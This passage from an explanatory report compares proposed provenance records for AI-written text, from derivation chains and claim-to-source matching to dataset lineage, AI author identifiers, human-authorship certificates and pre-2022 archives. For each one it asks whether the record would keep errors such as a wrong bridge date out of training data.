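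Different names on the labels don't show that the texts are independent either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come from different companies, and both completed the old papers with "vegetative electron microscopy". If Snoswell and colleagues are right about Common Crawl, the two models probably learned the phrase from the same archive. A developer who took the models' agreement as confirmation would count one scanning or translation error twice.

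People have shared sources in the same way since long before chatbots. Several local historians may have copied the same wrong date from one guidebook. Readers can infer from a human label that the writer could have checked the records, unlike a chatbot answering from memory, but not that she did.

Records that link a claim to its evidence would show more directly how many independent sources support it, although *GenProve* (2026) cautions that even a correct link can leave out opposing evidence. Each of the five pages about Elmsby would need to show where the date came from. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes something similar for the whole web, with pages that declare their chain of derivation as well as their origin. For the travel blogs, that chain would have to include a chatbot conversation that neither visitor thought worth mentioning.

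## What other provenance records have been proposed?

A record that links each claim in a text to its source could expose some of the errors that an authorship label misses. Other proposed records cover a text's earlier sources, its path into a dataset, the person responsible for it, or evidence that a person wrote it. These help a developer find text or decide how much weight to give it, but they don't show whether the text is correct. Several proposals exist only as written descriptions or prototypes, and none of the published tests measured whether a record kept errors out of a newly trained model.

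### Declaring where a text came from

*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a page format called Agent Text Markup Language (ATML), for programs that read the web on people's behalf. A website would offer an ATML version of each page alongside the ordinary one. The publisher would fill in who or what wrote the page, who commissioned it, and which sources it derives from, with each source's address and the date of retrieval. Another field would give the degree of human oversight on a four-level scale:

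- **Level 0:** a model wrote the page and nobody reviewed it.
- **Level 1:** a model wrote the page, and a person edited it and takes responsibility for its accuracy.
- **Level 2:** a person wrote the page with some help from AI in research, drafting or editing.
- **Level 3:** a person wrote the page without AI.

Programs would give the most weight to factual claims at Level 3 and the least to claims at Level 0. The guesthouse page about the Elmsby footbridge would be at Level 1 because the owner edited the chatbot's paragraph, although she never checked the date. The travel blog that repeated the date would be at Level 2, which the proposal treats as equal to traditional human writing. The scale has the same weakness as an authorship label because it measures how much people worked on the text, not whether they looked at the evidence.

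The list of sources is more useful. Each page would have a signed certificate, built on the C2PA standard for signed metadata, that refers to the certificates of its sources. A program could follow these references back and give a page's claims less weight if it found only AI-written pages. A developer could apply the same rule when choosing training text. The lack of a human-written primary source would be a good reason to distrust the 1874 date, because a correct date should lead back to the town's records.

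However, publishers list sources for the whole page rather than for each claim. If the guesthouse owner also listed a council leaflet that she used for the museum's opening hours, the chain would reach a human-written source and pass the test, even though the leaflet never mentions the bridge. She would also have trouble listing the chatbot's answer, which normally has no public address. The chain also depends on every publisher declaring its sources correctly. If each did so 70% of the time, a three-step chain would be complete only about a third of the time.

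Publishers can also lie. A signature shows who made a false declaration, and publishers who made them systematically would lose their keys, but someone has to discover the false declarations first. The cost of the system could exclude small websites, so the proposal relies on publishing platforms such as WordPress to build it in. That would spare the guesthouse owner the technical work, but she would still have to declare the chatbot. The proposal does not test whether any of this works.

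### Finding earlier copies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes "fuzzy provenance", which searches for earlier copies of a text and doesn't depend on the writer's honesty. A reader would highlight a passage and see any watermark or signed metadata, followed by a list of other web pages with exactly the same words.

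As an optional addition, AI companies would let search engines index what their free chatbots have written. Each conversation would have its own web address and date and show only the chatbot's side, without personal information. A search for the Elmsby paragraph could then bring up the conversation that produced it, labelled as a chatbot record.

This would give developers a partial list of the text that chatbots have written, which they now lack. The memo points out that developers could easily keep the conversations out of training by excluding the web domains that host them. But that would not remove the guesthouse page, which is on a different domain. To find copies like hers, a developer would have to compare the whole corpus with the records.

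Editing makes this comparison harder. Suppose the owner replaced ten of the paragraph's 200 words. The other 190 would form at most 11 unbroken runs, so at least one would have 18 words or more, and a search for shared runs of 15 words would find the page. If she replaced every tenth word, no run would be longer than nine words and the search would miss it. Searching for shorter runs would find more edited copies, but also more pages that share only a common phrase or a quotation.

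A match also doesn't show which text came first, because a chatbot can reproduce a sentence that a person published years earlier. The date of the conversation helps only if the developer knows when the page appeared. When a visitor repeats the wrong date in his own words, there may be no match.

The largest obstacle is privacy, because someone could use the chatbot's answers to work out what a user had asked. The Federation of American Scientists suggests removing precise locations from the records, but this might delete the name "Elmsby" from the one conversation that would explain the page. Asking users to opt in would protect them better, though the Federation accepts that this could make the records much less reliable. Its memo includes a mock-up of the display but doesn't report a test of it.

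### Linking claims to sources

Matching wording can reveal a copy, but matching meaning can reveal a claim that the sources don't support. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a system that does this for chatbot answers about a fixed set of scientific papers:

1. A language model breaks each paper into short factual claims, and another program finds sentences in the paper that may support each claim.
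2. A user asks a question. A chatbot answers it, and a language model breaks the answer into claims too.
3. The system selects the papers' most relevant claims and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
4. The user sees which claims in the answer have a match, which have none, and which relevant claims the answer left out.

The system's operator does all the recording, so the papers' authors don't have to add anything. The extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts, and 62% of those that a language model had listed for another set.

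Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers, who edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. Their average trust in the chatbot was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. But they kept about as much of each draft, with similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means no changes. The NASA researchers also found PaperTrail harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it left less time and attention for editing.

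The study measured how much the researchers edited, not whether they corrected errors. It therefore doesn't show whether their lower trust was justified.

A program could remove every unsupported claim before training, or mark it for checking, so a developer would not have to rely on readers to act on their doubts. The current system takes about 90 seconds to answer a question and match the claims. At that speed, processing a million pages one after another would take nearly three years, though a developer could run many copies at once.

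Finding suitable sources is harder. PaperTrail relies on its papers being correct. If one of them contained "vegetative electron microscopy", the nonsense phrase from the scanning and translation errors, an answer that repeated the phrase would count as supported. If nobody had put Elmsby's records online, the correct date and the wrong one would both count as unsupported.

### When a cited source made no difference

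*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) records which documents a model retrieved, which it cited, and which changed its answer. It records the last two separately because a model might answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree.

They tested the citations on 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters received ten documents for each question and could cite two. It answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, and its average citation score was 71.6%. The score combines the share of cited documents that were expected with the share of expected documents that were cited. For example, a model that cites one of two expected documents and one irrelevant document scores 50%. The check compares only the documents' titles, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that the cited passage supports the answer.

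To measure a document's influence, the system removes it and has the model answer again. The score is

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations,

where each change runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A cited document with a low score counts as a "hallucinated citation", and an uncited document with a high score counts as "uncited influential".

Faizan and Alharthi give one example, in which a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected documents. But one of those documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents were above it. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

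This gap probably exists, but the example is weak evidence for it. The threshold is normally the median of the ten scores, so the system labels at least about half of the documents influential however much they matter. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so the "weak" cited document must have scored at least about 0.65, even if the other nine had the maximum score. Removing almost any document apparently changed most of the answer's words, perhaps because a small model's wording changes easily. Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removal test on all the questions because it would have required about 11 answers per question instead of one.

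A developer couldn't add this record to a web page later, because the chatbot's operator would have to save the retrieved documents and run the test with the same model. The record could then show that five pages with different citations all depended on the same uncited document, and so were not five independent sources, but it would not show whether that document was correct.

### Tracing a training record back to its source

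Developers can keep a history of their own datasets even if publishers and chatbot operators record nothing. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, designed a program for this after noticing that developers usually can't find a person's writing when asked to remove it. Authors' names are lost when programs turn documents into tokens and pack them together.

When the developer saves a training record, OriginBlame stores a hash of the record, along with links to the source document, its authors, its licence and its year. A separate index counts the tokens from each document, so the developer can still find the document's position in the packed file. The developer can look up the source of any record, or all the records from a given source or author. If someone reported that the guesthouse page had the wrong date, the developer could find every record made directly from that page.

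Xue tested the program on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on only 99. Without a record-level history, the developer would have to delete all 10,000 records to be sure of removing that person's work, 101 times as many as necessary. Another contributor had worked on 7,953 records, so deleting the whole sample would remove only 1.3 times as many as necessary.

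The second contributor was InternetArchiveBot, a program that repairs dead links. Filtering by authorship records can remove too much text. A developer who removed every page that a program had edited would lose about four-fifths of the sample, mostly because of small repairs. In Xue's sample, all the records from the four contributors tested came from pages with several authors, so removing one person's records would also remove other people's writing.

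Keeping the history slowed one common data-processing system by 1.3% to 4.0% on the Wikipedia pages and another by 2.1% to 19.0%. After Xue changed 10% of the records, deleted 5% and added 5% new ones, the program restored links for 96% to 98% of the resulting records.

Finding the right records is easier than making a trained model forget them. Xue fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on questions and answers from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, then tried to remove what it had learned from three contributors' records. With one removal method, using those contributors' exact records damaged the rest of the model's knowledge less than using the same number of random records. Perplexity on the remaining text rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with the exact records, and to at least 7.4 with random ones.

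But the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with 5% to 45% for random records. The more careful removal was therefore also less complete by this measure. A second method had little effect on either kind of record. These are single runs on one small model, but they suggest that developers should use the history to remove text before training whenever they can.

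OriginBlame can't add a history to an existing dataset, and it relies on sources that already name their authors, such as Wikipedia's edit history. It also records only one step, from the original document to the training record. For the 1874 date, the history would go back to the guesthouse website but not to the chatbot before it. If the developer had a model rewrite the page as questions and answers, the history would link those to the page but omit the rewriting.

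### Naming a person responsible for an AI author

A developer or editor who finds an error in a scientific paper written by an AI agent may not know whom to ask about it. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a permanent identifier for such agents, modelled on ORCID, the identifier system for human researchers.

An AICID record would contain the agent's name, type, base model and version, creation date, and published works. It would also name at least one human operator, who would have to log in with an ORCID to register the agent. Publishers would ask for the identifier when they received a paper, then pass it to the databases that list scientific articles.

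The proposal draws on Project Rachel, in which Monperrus and colleagues (2025) created an AI author that published more than a dozen papers, was cited, and was invited to review another paper. Readers couldn't tell from the databases that this author was a program.

With AICID, a developer could find all of an agent's papers and avoid treating agreement among them as independent evidence. The developer could also give less weight to an agent with a poor record. This could be valuable, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents differed greatly in how many of their reported numbers a checker could trace to a source.

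But the operator decides when an agent has become a new author. One operator might register a new identifier for each new model, while another might keep the same one through several upgrades. A developer worried about subliminal learning would need to know which base model wrote each paper, and the identifier alone might not show that.

An operator who wants to hide an agent can also submit its papers under a human name. Vidal and Monperrus note that AI identities have already obtained identifiers in systems meant for people. The two researchers have published an early prototype of AICID but no test of it. If an operator is honest, the developer could use the identifier to find someone to ask about a suspicious number, but it would not provide the files needed to check that number.

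### Certificates of human authorship

Book organisations label human writing instead. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, verifies an author's identity and has the author sign a licence agreement for each book. In the agreement, the author promises that the book contains no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text, according to the Guild's explanation of its certification mark. The author then receives the mark and a registration number. *Who wrote your book?* in The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that about 6,500 titles had the mark.

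Other schemes ask for more than a promise:

- **Librinova**, a French self-publishing company, runs the book through detection software. An auditor also reads it and interviews the author. About 200 books have passed.
- **Books by People**, a British company, scans the manuscript and examines early drafts and research materials, according to Últimas Noticias' *Books by People*.
- **ProudlyHuman**, an Australian organisation, combines several detectors and has a person review unclear cases, according to the Reuters Institute. It also checks that the published text is the same as the one it examined.

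Canada's writers' union launched its own certificate in November 2026. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026) reports that one of the first questions the union received was how it would check that authors used the label honestly.

Detectors do not fully establish whether a person wrote a text. The Reuters Institute describes a test by Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the news outlet Indicator, who prepared 588 AI-written texts to exploit weaknesses in the detector Pangram, such as rhyme and archaic language. Pangram classified 86% of them as human. Someone seeking a false certificate has a reason to look for such weaknesses, though the 86% figure isn't Pangram's error rate on ordinary text. Drafts and research notes seem harder to fake convincingly, but a determined author could have a model write those too.

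A developer could use certified books for recent human writing, but there are very few of them. If the 6,500 Authors Guild titles average 80,000 words, they contain about 520 million words, less than 0.01% of the size of the web collection FineWeb. The certificate doesn't give anyone permission to train on the book. A developer who gets permission might find the books more useful for testing whether a filter wrongly removes new human writing than for training.

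Certificates provide little information about the evidence behind a text. According to The Straits Times, most current schemes allow limited use of AI for tasks such as research and grammar checks. A local historian could therefore ask a chatbot when the Elmsby footbridge opened, get the wrong date, repeat it in her own words, and honestly obtain a certificate.

### Why old archives need no label

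Text that an archive saved before chatbots existed doesn't need a certificate, because its date is already good evidence that a person wrote it. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare such text to low-background steel in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. Steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945 is free of the radioactive contamination they caused, so manufacturers value it for sensitive instruments. Developers may similarly value text collected before generative AI became widely available in 2022.

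The date has to be trustworthy. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps on files are easy to change, and the backdated posts on PhysicsForums show how a website's dates can mislead a developer. An independent archive's capture dates are safer. The holder can also publish a hash of the whole collection, which lets others detect changes made after the hash was published, but not earlier ones.

An archive loses some of its value with age, unlike steel. A page from 2021 will still be right that a bridge opened in 1847, but if the bridge has since closed, the page may lead a model to tell visitors that it is still open. If 3% of an archive's statements went out of date each year, for example, about 89% would still be current after four years and about 74% after ten. The archive would also lack any subjects and words that emerged after it was collected.

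Developers therefore have to add newer text, and they again need a way to tell who wrote it. Burden and colleagues suggest that data from 2024 might still be clean enough, partly because future tools may be able to remove that year's less sophisticated AI text. Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that about 11% of crawlable pages were AI-written at the start of 2025, so a collection from 2024 would contain some AI text, but much less than one from today.

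An old date doesn't make a text accurate either, and an archive from 2021 would preserve "vegetative electron microscopy".

### A right of access to old human data

If old human data becomes essential for training, companies that already hold a lot of it will have an advantage over newcomers. Burden and colleagues are especially concerned about companies that ran email, messaging and grammar-checking services before 2022, because they have large private datasets that nobody can collect again.

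A newcomer could try to get this data through European competition law, but it would be difficult. It would usually have to show that the company holding the data dominates its market, that its refusal to share hinders competitors, and that it has no good reason to refuse. The company could cite copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Such cases take years, and a start-up has little reason to spend its money on one. In 2021, Germany introduced a rule designed for claims to data, but it has not yet proved effective.

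Burden and colleagues propose requiring holders of large uncontaminated datasets to give access to anyone who can show a need for it, in return for payment based on reasonable costs. An independent "data trustee" would preserve data from before 2022 and collect new data that it could verify as uncontaminated. For sensitive data, developers could use federated learning, training a model where the data is stored without ever receiving a copy. A fund could collect royalties and pass some of them to the main contributors, and non-commercial research could get free or cheaper access.

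The proposal would help newcomers less with public web text, because Common Crawl already offers snapshots going back to 2008. It would help most with private messages and documents, which are also the hardest to share safely. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central store could leak, that someone could deliberately contaminate it, and that its managers would have to remain trustworthy for decades.

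The case for forcing companies to share private data also depends on how much harm AI text does. Burden and colleagues argue for precaution because the harm may be hard to reverse. That is a reasonable argument for preserving old data now, which costs relatively little, but a weaker one for compulsory access to private data. Models degrade much less when developers keep human text in the training data, and developers can already do this with public archives.

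### One wrong figure and four records

Suppose a reporter for a county news site asks a chatbot how many of the county's iron footbridges have closed since 2000. The chatbot answers 41%, but the figure in the county's survey is 14%. The reporter writes an article in his own words, includes the 41%, and links to the survey for the total number of bridges.

**A derivation chain** might make the error harder to notice. If the reporter lists both the chatbot and the survey as sources, the chain leads to a human-written primary source and the article passes the automatic test. If he lists only the chatbot, a program will give the article less weight, but it would do so even if the chatbot's figure were correct. If he lists only the survey, the false figure appears to come from the survey.

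**A link between claims and sources** could expose the error. A system like PaperTrail could compare the article's 41% with the survey's 14%, if the survey is in its collection and the program detects the difference. It might miss the difference, because a program that compares general meaning rates two sentences as very similar when they differ only in a number.

**A dataset history** would let the developer trace the training record to the article and perhaps to the reporter's name, but it would not reveal the error. Once someone found the error, the developer could use the history to remove every record made from the article, though not records from other websites that had copied the figure.

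A certificate of human authorship would be accurate, because the reporter wrote every sentence, but it would not expose the error. If the developer gave certified writing extra weight, the wrong figure would have more influence on the next model.

Of the four, only the link between claims and sources could expose the error directly, but the others could make that link more useful. The checking program could use a derivation chain to identify the survey as the source to fetch, and the developer could use a dataset history to find which records to remove after the check failed.

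| Proposal | What it records | Who must act | How a developer could use it | Tests so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-first web | Author, sources and level of human oversight | Publishers | Give less weight to chains with no human source | None | Publishers can omit sources or lie, and sources are listed by page, not by claim |
| Fuzzy provenance | Exact matches, possibly including chatbot records | Search engines and AI companies | Find copies of chatbot answers | Mock-up only | Misses rewritten text and raises privacy problems |
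| PaperTrail | Matches between claims in an answer and claims in papers | Operator of the question-answering system | Remove or check unsupported claims | 26 researchers trusted the chatbot less but edited no more | Assumes the papers are correct |
| ProvenAI | Documents retrieved, cited and influential | Chatbot operator | Find answers that depend on the same document | Citations on 7,405 questions; one published example of influence | Influence score is crude and doesn't measure accuracy |
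| OriginBlame | Source and authors of each training record | Developer | Find and remove records from a bad source | 219,555 Wikipedia pages, plus Linux source code | Covers one step and can't be added later |
| AICID | AI author, base model and human operator | Operators and publishers | Group or weight papers by agent | Early prototype only | Operators can submit papers under human names |
| Human-authorship certificates | A promise, sometimes backed by detectors, drafts or interviews | Authors and certifying bodies | Find recent human writing | In use for thousands of books; no measured error rate | Few texts, and no check on facts |
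| Dated archives | When an archive saved a text | Archives | Train on text from before chatbots | In use, without a test of this purpose | Goes out of date and keeps old errors |
| Right of access to human data | Uncontaminated data held by companies or a trustee | Lawmakers, data holders and a trustee | Train on human data that others hold | None | Privacy, and the need to verify new data |
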